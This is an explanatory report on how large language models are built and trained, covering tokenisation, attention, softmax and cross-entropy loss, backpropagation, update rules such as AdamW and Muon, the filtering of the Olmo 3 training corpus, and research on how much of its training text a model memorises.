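# How large language models are trained on text, what is fixed after training, and whether their behaviour is planned or emergent

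## What a language model is and what its developers write

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each piece of text in a fixed list comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, whose output depends on both the text and a very large set of stored numbers. Developers write the program that does the arithmetic, but a training program sets the stored numbers. It runs the network on existing text and repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers so that the pieces that actually came next get higher probabilities.

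People decide almost everything about how a language model is made, but nobody writes down what it will output when a user asks about tax law or a broken boiler. Arguments over whether a chatbot "only follows its programming" depend on this distinction, and drawing it precisely requires some understanding of how the model works.

### From text to probabilities

A token is a word, part of a word or other short piece of text that the model reads or produces as one unit. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a list called the vocabulary. OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 entries, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Five have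 a vocabulary of 250,624 entries, and the smallest, meant for phones, has one of 64,256. A smaller vocabulary suits a device with little memory, but the same text takes up more tokens.

The stored numbers are called parameters, or weights. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

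A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the tokens so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. The network first uses each token's number to look up a vector, an ordered list of up to several thousand numbers that is part of the parameters. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, has two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately, multiplying it by large tables of parameters with a simple non-linear step between multiplications.

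Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through attention on a text of three tokens, "refund order please". The attention layer uses its parameters to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position. It compares the query at the last position with all three keys, which gives similarity scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Scaling and normalising turn these scores into shares of 31, 44 and 25 per cent. The output for the last position is the average of the three value vectors, weighted by those shares, so the vector at "please" now also carries information about "refund" and "order". Each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

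Full attention gives every token direct access to all earlier ones, but the memory it needs grows with the length of the text, so recent models use it in only some layers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) restricts attention in three of every four layers to a window of 4,096 tokens. Kimi K3 uses full attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses it in one of every four layers, and the other three compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. For the purposes of this report, these designs are variations on one scheme.

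After the last layer, the network compares the vector at the final position with one stored vector per vocabulary entry, by multiplying the two number by number and adding up. This yields one score for each entry. The stored output vectors are parameters and stay the same from text to text; the final-position vector changes, which is why the same token can score high after one text and low after another. Scores can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

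pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the score of entry i and n is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential function exp makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the step with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

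A forward pass produces only probabilities. To generate text, ordinary code chooses one token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the input and runs the forward pass again. This generation loop continues until the code chooses a special end token or reaches a length limit. The same loop produces answers to questions. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the input asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with a cue for an answer. One would expect "Charles" to get a high probability, and then "Darwin" once "Charles" has been appended.

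Each token comes from a finite list, but the number of possible continuations grows rapidly with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of just 20 tokens. No developer could go through them all and mark which ones should follow which text.

### From random numbers to a released model

The parameters start out random because researchers do not know how to choose good values in advance (*Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Quanta Magazine). *DepthBench* (2026) draws the starting values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the default in the Allen Institute's training code, so nearly all of them lie between −0.06 and 0.06. A network with these random values outputs gibberish.

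Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, trains the network to predict the next token in a large corpus. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes the routine as guessing, checking and updating. The check produces a number called the loss, which is high when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. The update then changes every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Pretraining is most of the work. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining and two shorter stages on more selected text took about 47 of the about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished version.

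The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the words "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit", it can plausibly continue with the function. If it is instead given a polite request for the same function, it would probably not produce a useful answer, as CSET points out, because text that starts with a request can continue in many other ways.

Post-training is later training on example answers and scored attempts, meant to produce behaviour the developer has chosen. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, which uses requests paired with correct responses, and preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses in which a judge, usually a person, has accepted one and rejected the other. For its largest model, the K2 Team instead trained five specialised versions by reinforcement learning, including one for search and one for scientific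 reasoning, then merged their parameters into a single model. The merging took a few minutes, and a final round of training on demonstrations followed.

Throughout training, the code periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the model's parameters at that moment. The K2 Team published 380 of them. Developers choose one checkpoint to release to the public, either as files to download or through a website. The final parameters of the K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model fill 70 gigabytes. Using a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it normally does not change the parameters.

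### What people choose and what the training run computes

Programmers write the rules that a conventional program follows. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, and some users' conversations with it became so personal that they asked him to leave the room while they typed. Weizenbaum had given it keywords and patterns for turning a user's sentence into a reply, so anyone puzzled by an answer could trace it to a rule he had written.

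The code of a language model can be just as short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits training and text generation into 200 lines of Python, and he describes everything beyond that as efficiency. A summary of the project, The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), lists the settings: a corpus of 32,000 names, a vocabulary of 27 (the letters and one boundary marker), vectors of 16 numbers, one layer, and texts of at most 16 tokens. In the usual layout, these settings give 4,192 parameters: 432 for the input vectors, 256 for the vectors that mark positions, 1,024 for attention, 2,048 for the feed-forward part, and 432 for the output vectors.

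The settings alone do not determine the values of the 4,192 parameters, which also depend on the training text. If Karpathy had run the same code on a list of rivers, the values would have been different. He wrote no rule about which letters tend to follow which in a name, so whatever the finished model captures of those patterns is stored in the parameters.

Large models split in the same way. The table uses the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model as an example because Ettinger and colleagues published the whole recipe.

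| Who or what settles it | Item | In Olmo 3 Base 32B |
|---|---|---|
| People write or choose it | Program code | The Allen Institute's OLMo-core |
| | Network shape | 64 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers |
| | Tokenizer | The one from OLMo-2, with 100,278 entries |
| | Corpus | A mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, 76 per cent of them from web pages |
| | Loss | Minus the logarithm of the probability of the true next token, averaged, plus a small term that restrains the scores |
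| | Update rule | A form of gradient descent (many small changes that lower the loss), with a cap on large gradients |
| | Schedule | About 8 million tokens per update; step size rises for 2,000 updates, then falls along a cosine curve |
| | Stopping point | 5.5 trillion tokens, on a schedule drawn up for 5.93 trillion |
| The training run computes it | Every parameter value | About 32 billion numbers |

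The boundary in the table is a little less clean than it looks, because developers set some entries in the upper part by picking a procedure and accepting its result. A tokenizer's vocabulary usually comes from a counting procedure that keeps merging pieces of text that often appear next to each other, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The K2 Team took its learning rates, which set the size of the update steps, from a rule it had fitted across models of different sizes, and it chose its mix of text by predicted test scores. Developers can still say what each entry in the upper part is for, and they could have overruled the procedures' results.

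Developers can read the value of any single parameter in a model with 32 billion of them, and researchers sometimes alter a few to see what changes. But Quanta Magazine writes that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation." Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher quoted in the magazine, compares the work to growing a tomato, in which the gardener waters and weeds but has no idea how the plant works.

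That comparison suits one long pretraining run, when developers do little except keep the machines running, but it understates how much they do in the rest of the process. Ettinger and colleagues ran the stage after pretraining twice in parallel, merged the results and tested them before choosing a checkpoint. They also ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings. Plant breeding seems a closer comparison, because a breeder chooses among outcomes with a purpose in mind but doesn't design any of them directly.

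This raises two questions. Training computes the parameters, which developers then save and ship, so what is fixed once training stops, and what can still vary? And can a model's behaviour be called planned if nobody wrote it, but people chose the text, the loss and the checkpoint it came from?

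## Optimisation: how prediction errors become parameter values

Optimisation is the search for values of adjustable quantities that make a chosen number low. In language model training, the quantities are the model's parameters and the number is the loss. Developers aim for a low loss because no known method finds the lowest loss a large network could reach. They usually end a pretraining run because the model has processed the planned amount of text.

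### The loss and its slopes

Jurafsky and Martin start from a general formula called cross-entropy, which compares the model's probabilities with what actually happened:

L = −(y₁ log p₁ + y₂ log p₂ + … + yₙ log pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to vocabulary entry i, and yᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others. Every term but one is therefore zero, which leaves L = −log pₜ, where t is the true token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 100,278 entries of Olmo 3's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.5, which is roughly where training starts.

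The loss uses logarithms because the probability a model assigns to a whole text is the product of its probabilities at each position, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Lowering the average loss is therefore equivalent to raising the probability the model assigns to the corpus. At every position the network receives the true earlier tokens, even where its own prediction was wrong, so one forward pass over 8,192 tokens yields about 8,000 predictions to check.

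To lower the loss, the training code needs to know how it responds to each adjustable number. The gradient is the list of these responses: one slope per number, which gives the change in the loss for a tiny increase in that number. For the scores z that go into the softmax, the slopes take two lines to derive. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L = −zₜ + log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

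The slope of the logarithm with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is just pᵢ. The term −zₜ adds −1 if i is the true token and nothing otherwise. So

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

The slope is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome. It is positive for every wrong token and negative for the true one, and it shrinks to zero as the predicted probability of the true token approaches 1.

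In an example with a three-token vocabulary, tokens A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the true next token is B. Gradient descent multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to each score by a step size, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from that score.

| | A | B (true) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Slope | 0.67 | −0.76 | 0.09 |
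| Score after | 1.67 | 1.38 | −0.05 |
| Probability after | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.95, although A is still more likely than B. If the slopes had stayed constant during the step, the loss would have fallen by 0.51 instead of 0.46. This difference grows with the step size, which is one reason to keep steps small. The other reason is that the same context may continue differently next time. With a step size of 10, B would end up with a probability of almost 1, and if A followed the next time the context occurred, the loss would be 13.2, higher than an untrained model's.

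### Backpropagation

In a real network, the forward pass computes the scores from the parameters, so training can change the scores only by changing the parameters. Backpropagation finds the slope for each parameter by applying the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time.

To extend the three-token example by one step, suppose vectors have only two numbers, the vector at the final position is (1, 1), and the stored output vectors are (2, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, −1) for C. Multiplying each output vector by the final-position vector, number by number, and adding the results gives the scores 2, 1 and 0. The slope for each number in B's output vector is the slope for B's score times the matching number in the final-position vector. Both slopes are −0.76, so gradient descent will raise both numbers in B's output vector.

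The final-position vector also has slopes. Each of its numbers affected all three scores, so its slope adds up three contributions:

- For the first number: 0.665 × 2 − 0.755 × 0 + 0.090 × 1 = 1.42
- For the second number: 0.665 × 0 − 0.755 × 1 − 0.090 × 1 = −0.85

The loss would fall if the layers below had produced a smaller first number and a larger second one. Training can't adjust this vector directly, because the last layer computed it from its own parameters and the vectors it received. The code therefore repeats the two calculations there, to find slopes for the layer's parameters and for the vectors that came in. Attention layers carry the error back to earlier positions. In "refund order please", the vector at "order" supplied 44 per cent of the average, so the value vector at "order" receives 44 per cent of the error.

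The procedure ends at the input vectors. If a token doesn't occur in the text, the slopes for its input vector are zero, but every output vector changes a little because the model assigned some probability to every vocabulary entry.

One could also find the slopes by changing each parameter slightly in turn, rerunning the network and measuring the change in the loss. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that would take 32 billion forward passes per update. Backpropagation does two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so it finds all 32 billion slopes with roughly the computation of two forward passes. The calculation uses no information about what a parameter is for.

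### What a low loss requires

Suppose that A follows a certain context seven times in ten and B three times. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The average slope for A's score is q − 0.7, which is zero at q = 0.7. The best prediction therefore matches the frequencies, and its loss is 0.61. An even split has a loss of 0.69. Assigning A a probability of 0.99 raises the loss to 1.39, because the loss is very large in the three cases out of ten where A does not occur.

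The 0.61 that remains is irreducible loss. The average loss is the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable the text is, plus a penalty that is zero only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Training can reduce the penalty but not the entropy. Scaling laws, the formulas that forecast loss from model size and amount of text, usually include a constant for the entropy. The entropy depends on the context, so if a sentence further back determines whether A or B follows, a model that can use that sentence can get below 0.61. A model can also get below 0.61 on its training text by memorising passages, but this doesn't help it on new text.

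Minimising the loss means matching how often statements appear in the training text, whether or not they are true. If three in ten writers repeat a wrong date for a battle and nothing in the context distinguishes them from the rest, the loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong date a probability of 0.3. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained on many sentences that continue "The professor said that" with "he" may link professors only with male pronouns.

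Their other examples show why prediction involves more than word frequencies. To predict "flowers" after "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", it helps to have something that works like the category of flowers. Completing "The square root of 4 is" calls for arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" calls for a fact about literature. The loss formula contains only the probability of the true token, with no term for categories, arithmetic or facts.

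There are two reasons to expect training to put such regularities into the parameters rather than a long list of remembered passages. First, the parameters lack room. Olmo 3's larger model trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, far too many to store them all word for word. Second, slopes add up over many pieces of text. A parameter change that makes verbs agree with their subjects lowers the loss in thousands of places at once, so the slopes from those places point in the same direction and add up. If a change helps with only one sentence, the slopes from other sentences may cancel that sentence's contribution.

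Both premises seem sound, but they support only the conclusion that, on text like the training text, the model will tend to predict as if it had the rule. They don't show how the network arrives at its predictions. The loss depends only on output probabilities, so two networks with the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

### One loss, several methods

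*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) makes this precise for addition on a clock face. The sums can be done with a lookup table, which has a separate entry for each pair of numbers, or with a single rule that applies to all pairs. With seven hours there are 49 pairs, and each has seven output probabilities that must add up to 1, so six of them are free. The lookup table therefore allows 49 × 6 = 294 independent changes to the predictions, while the shared rule allows only 6. Even when the two make identical predictions and so have identical losses, further training could correct a single sum in the lookup table, whereas a change to the shared rule alters all the sums together.

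That is mathematically possible, and in practice training doesn't always arrive at the same option. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small transformers to follow the order of three or five objects through as many as 100 shuffles, on data from a million random sequences. Some networks combined neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on, which takes about seven rounds for 100 shuffles. Others first computed whether the shuffles amounted to an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar pairing scheme to find the correct order among the rest. The task and the loss were the same in each case. Some runs learned different methods even though they differed only in the order of the training examples, which a random seed determines.

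Li and colleagues looked for evidence of the two methods inside the networks. They replaced internal vectors with vectors from a different input and recorded when the answer changed. They also trained simple classifiers to predict the odd-or-even result from intermediate layers. They treat the signs they found as necessary but not sufficient for identifying either method, so the real mechanisms may be messier than the two descriptions.

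Their results also complicate the claim that the loss does not distinguish between methods. Networks that used pairing alone generally stayed accurate on longer sequences and tended to reach a lower loss sooner. The loss therefore slightly favoured pairing alone, but gradient descent still left many networks with the other method. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also found a link between loss and method. It tracked the loss of small transformers during training and found plateaus, each close to the loss of one of four simple predictors. In that study, the loss was a good clue to what the network was doing at the time. It can be a clue whenever the methods make different predictions on the text used to measure it.

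For language models trained on ordinary text, the loss is a useful but incomplete guide to later performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero. Models with a lower pretraining loss usually did better on later tasks. But some models with similar losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups of models, some with a lower loss did worse. *Nexus* (2026) reports a modified update rule that gives better results on later tasks at the same pretraining loss. It also tested Muon, a newer update rule, and found that its results on later tasks were about what its loss would predict.

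### Batches and update rules

The simplest update rule subtracts from each parameter its slope times a step size, the learning rate. Computing exact slopes for the whole corpus would require processing trillions of tokens before each update, so the code estimates them from a batch, a small sample of the text. Ettinger and colleagues used batches of 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens for the larger Olmo 3 model, which works out to about 656,000 updates over the pretraining run. If the sequences are independent, a batch four times as large halves the noise in the estimate but takes four times as much computation.

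AdamW, the standard rule for language models in recent years, adjusts the step for each parameter separately. It keeps two running averages per parameter, m for the slope g and v for the squared slope. Leaving out a correction for the first few updates, the rule is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η(m / (√v + ε) + λθ)

Here θ is the parameter and η is the learning rate. The constants β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly old slopes fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a parameter's slope stays at 0.001, then m and √v are both 0.001, their ratio is 1, and the parameter moves by η. A parameter whose slope stays at 10 also moves by η, whereas plain gradient descent would move it ten thousand times as far as the first parameter. If a slope keeps its size but changes sign at every update, m almost cancels out, and with β₁ at 0.9 the parameter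 moves by only about a twentieth of η. AdamW therefore takes larger steps when successive batches give slopes of the same sign than when the sign keeps changing.

The last term, λθ, is weight decay. With λ at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00026, it shrinks a parameter by 0.0026 per cent per update. If nothing else changed the parameter, its value would halve in about 27,000 updates.

Muon updates each table of parameters as a whole. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on models for Portuguese, spells out the name as "MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz". Momentum is the running average of the slopes. For a table of parameters, this average is also a table, and it is the sum of separate patterns of change, each with its own strength. Often a few patterns dominate. Newton–Schulz is a short series of matrix multiplications that brings all the strengths close to 1. If two patterns have strengths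 of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves a hundred times as far along the strong one, while Muon moves about equally far along both. Muon also uses less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of two.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a recipe that combines several rules. The model reads text and images and has 552 billion parameters in its main network, plus 196 billion in memory tables whose entries it looks up by short runs of tokens.

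| Part of the recipe | Setting in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|
| Parameter tables in the layers | Muon with momentum 0.95, weight decay 0.1, typical size of an update (before the learning rate) 0.18 |
| Normalisation weights, biases, scaling factors | AdamW with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻²⁰; weight decay 0.1 on normalisation weights only |
| Input vectors, output vectors, memory tables | Momentum 0.95, with rows and columns of the update rescaled to equal size; no weight decay |
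| Batch | 100.6 million tokens throughout |
| Learning rate | Rises over 2,000 updates to 0.00026; stays there until 28 trillion tokens; falls to 0.000026 by 40 trillion; stays there until 45 trillion |

At that batch size, training on 45 trillion tokens takes about 447,000 updates. The learning rate starts near zero because the running averages are unreliable at first and large steps can destabilise a randomly initialised network. It falls late in the run because noise from the batches would keep shifting the parameters if the step size stayed constant, and smaller steps let them settle.

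### Which choices rest on theory

Some properties of this process can be proved. Cross-entropy is lowest when predictions match the true frequencies. Backpropagation gives exact slopes, apart from rounding. A small enough step against those slopes lowers the loss on the batch, unless all of them are zero. But this last result doesn't specify how small the step must be or guarantee anything about the loss at the end of the run.

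Developers mostly rely on trial runs to choose the numerical settings in the training recipe. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) considers four learning rates, six values of weight decay and, for its largest model, six batch sizes. Trying every combination would take 144 runs for each amount of data, so the search starts from the previous best combination and tests its neighbours. The settings also interact. AdamW applies weight decay once per update, so halving the batch size doubles the number of times each parameter shrinks over the same text.

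Since full-size trials cost too much, developers often tune a small model and carry the settings over to a larger one. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) does this from a model of 124 million parameters, but halves AdamW's learning rate at each step up in size. Ettinger and colleagues instead raised the learning rate. They developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then gave the 32-billion-parameter model a peak learning rate of 0.0006, twice that of the 7-billion one. They call this unintuitive, but note that doubling the batch size partly makes up for it. A settled theory of learning rates would probably leave less room for such opposite choices.

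Batch size is similarly unsettled. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek started with small batches and increased them to 75.5 million tokens for the smaller of two models. For V4.1-Flash it kept the batch size fixed. A run in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) used seven batch sizes in turn, from about 1 million to 25 million tokens, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. This rule has some theoretical basis, since the noise in an average falls with the square root of the sample size, but it doesn't determine when to enlarge the batch. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which compares many variants of Olmo 3's design, cites evidence that batch size makes little difference below a critical value. It uses the same training settings for all its models because tuning each model separately would be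 infeasible.

After Muon makes the singular values of an update matrix with m rows and n columns roughly equal, the matrix's entries have a typical size of 1/√max(m, n), which follows from geometry. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) therefore multiplies the learning rate by 0.2√max(m, n), so that Muon's updates are about as large as AdamW's. The square root cancels the effect of the matrix's shape, and 0.2 is an empirical estimate of the usual size of AdamW's updates. DeepSeek uses 0.18 for the same purpose.

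Teams have chosen Muon largely on the basis of comparisons. The *Tucano 2 Cool* team trained on about 25 billion tokens with AdamW alone and again with AdamW and Muon together. The size of the gradient fluctuated less with the combination (0.077 against 0.191 on the team's measure of volatility), and the team adopted it. This suggests a smoother training run, but not necessarily a better model. DeepSeek applies Muon separately to each attention head, one of the small attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. It argues that heads differ and so need different corrections, and it also reports that the change worked better when tried. For the new memory tables, DeepSeek replaced AdamW because its two running averages would have taken up too much memory. The replacement also did better in DeepSeek's tests.

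Developers may choose some settings out of habit. V4.1-Flash, the Olmo-core run and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* all set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95, though their models and aims are quite different. Developers also sometimes change a plan late. Ettinger and colleagues designed the smaller Olmo 3 model's learning-rate schedule for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched its second half to cover 5.93 trillion.

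### Specifying an objective without specifying a solution

Developers design an objective, which is a low average loss on the text they chose, and a way of searching for parameter values that meet it. They don't specify the solution. A programmer who writes a sorting program chooses the method the computer will use, whereas a developer who trains a network to sort specifies only what the output should be. Many settings of the parameters may produce that output, some with a general method and some with shortcuts that fail on longer lists, and the search stops at one of them. If the loss is low, the developer knows that the network met the objective on the measured text, but still has to find out how.

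Developers can influence which solution a network learns, but only indirectly. Li and colleagues first trained networks only to report whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. When they then trained them on the full task, the networks used the odd-or-even method, including pretrained ones that otherwise tended to use pairing alone. A different first stage, on artificial documents made of shuffles, led previously untrained networks to use pairing alone every time. The researchers could steer the choice because they had already examined the networks' internals and identified the two methods. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have also identified the procedures language models use for some simple tasks, such as retrieving a word from earlier in a sentence or simple arithmetic, and that models sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task.

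## Which text is used, and what the parameters retain of it

The claim that a language model comes from sifting the internet can refer to two processes. Before training, developers use filters to select the text for the corpus. During training, gradient descent stores some regularities of that text in the parameters and loses the rest. Developers can list their filters and count what each one removes, but researchers have to run experiments to estimate what training loses.

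### From web crawl to training corpus

Many developers keep their training corpus secret. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, don't disclose their training data. The Allen Institute, however, published the text and the filters for Olmo 3, so anyone can follow its corpus, Dolma 3, from raw web pages to the training run.

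About three quarters of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 of its snapshots, which run to the end of 2024. The archive is itself a selection. As Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out, no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. A program first stripped the formatting code from each page, and the later steps then cut the collection down:

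| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Start | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

The rule-based filters drop spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repeated lines, and pages that a language detector doesn't classify as English. The next two steps remove duplicates, which arise because the crawler returns to the same sites and sites copy one another. Only about 1.2 per cent of the documents reach the final corpus, but because many of those removed are duplicates, the share of distinct text that survives must be considerably higher.

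The search for repeated passages looks inside documents for any string of at least 500 bytes that occurs more than once. It removed 14 per cent of the remaining text but few whole documents. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese and English model, gives an example of what such a search finds, a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

Ettinger and colleagues then ranked the pages within each of 24 topics by quality, using the score of a small classifier trained to tell two sets of text apart. The negative examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. The positive examples came from OpenHermes-2.5, which consists of instructions with answers; ELI5, in which Reddit users explain things in simple terms; and UltraChat and WildChat, which contain conversations with chatbots. "Quality" here therefore means resemblance to a helpful answer. The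 score does not measure whether a page is true, and a good poem would probably score worse than a plain explanation of how locks work.

Developers disagree about how far to trust such classifiers. The Index team cleaned most of its corpus with fixed rules to avoid the bias that a model's judgements would add. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, developers adapted existing language models to grade web pages and kept only those with a high grade.

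The last step is to set the proportions of different kinds of text. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix of topics and sources. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions, fitted a formula that predicts these results from the mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted results. The chosen mix contains much more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In a trial with models of 1 billion parameters, it gave better results on average than the natural proportions, but slightly worse results on 13 of 54 tasks. When the team ran the search with tests of mathematics, coding or question answering alone, they got a different mix each time, so the choice of tests indirectly determines the mix of training text.

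The proportions also determine how often the model trains on the same page. One example in the report leaves out the bottom 40 per cent of a topic and includes the top 5 per cent seven times. The program code collection holds 137 billion tokens and supplies 409 billion to the final mix, so each piece appears three times on average. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 per cent of the mix.

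Academic PDFs are the second-largest source, and the team filtered them for personal information. A language model identified each document's type, and the team used this to remove documents of types not meant for the public. A conference paper that lists a name and employer stays in, while a bank statement with the same details is removed. Removing every document with a name and employer would have excluded most research papers. The filter removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs.

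### How much the parameters can hold

As argued in the previous section, the parameters lack the capacity to store the corpus word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, and each sequence carries 704 bits. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can lower its loss on it only by storing the sequences.

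A model can be used to compress text, because a passage to which it assigns probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits each training sequence took when encoded using the trained model, and subtracted this from the sequence's original 704 bits. The total difference is the amount the parameters store. It grew as the researchers added sequences, then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was 25.1 million bits, equal to the content of about 36,000 sequences. Across all model sizes, the limit was close to 3.6 bits per parameter.

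At that rate, 7 billion parameters hold 25 billion bits, or about 3 gigabytes. The web text in Dolma 3 averages 4.5 bytes per token, so 6 trillion tokens of it take up about 27 terabytes, roughly 8,500 times as much. That ratio overstates the gap, because ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well. If perfect compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, it would still be about 850 times as large.

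The figure of 3.6 bits is less certain than the conclusion. The largest model in the capacity test had 20 million parameters, and a model with 7 billion is 350 times larger. Gradient descent may also miss the best way of packing the sequences, so the measurement is a lower limit on capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a test with random labels. But developers usually store a parameter in 16 bits, and even if all 16 held training text, 7 billion parameters would hold 14 gigabytes. Extra precision doesn't seem to help much either. When Morris and colleagues doubled it from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

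### Memorisation and generalisation

The parameters can't hold the whole corpus, and Morris and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that they do hold. They use "memorisation" for information about the particular texts in the training set, and "generalisation" for information about the process that produces such texts, which is also useful for new texts. In their example, a training text gives the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that outputs the right digits may have memorised them, or it may be able to multiply.

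To separate the two, they compare the trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one with much more training text, which stands in for what general regularities can predict. With p(x) for the probability that the trained model gives to text x, and r(x) for the reference model's, their estimate comes down to

memorisation of x = log₂ p(x) − log₂ r(x), or zero if this is negative

If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If it takes 150 bits with both, the estimate of memorisation is zero, however accurately they predict the passage.

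The researchers then trained models on real web text that they had carefully deduplicated. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether it completed the other 32 exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every sequence, which is clear evidence of memorisation. With larger sets, the success rate fell but levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for sequences outside the training set. A model can't have memorised text it never trained on, so these remaining successes are evidence of generalisation.

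The loss on new text followed a similar pattern, rising as the training set approached the model's capacity and falling once the set exceeded it. One theory, which the researchers mention but don't claim to have proved, is that a model that can no longer store texts individually has to share information between them.

They also tested how well one can tell, from the loss alone, whether a text was in the training set. They used capacity and training set size to predict scores for three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The predicted scores were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, where 0.5 amounts to guessing. This gives some support for applying the capacity figure to models much larger than those in the original test. For current models, which train on over a hundred tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that the method will do no better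 than guessing on an average text.

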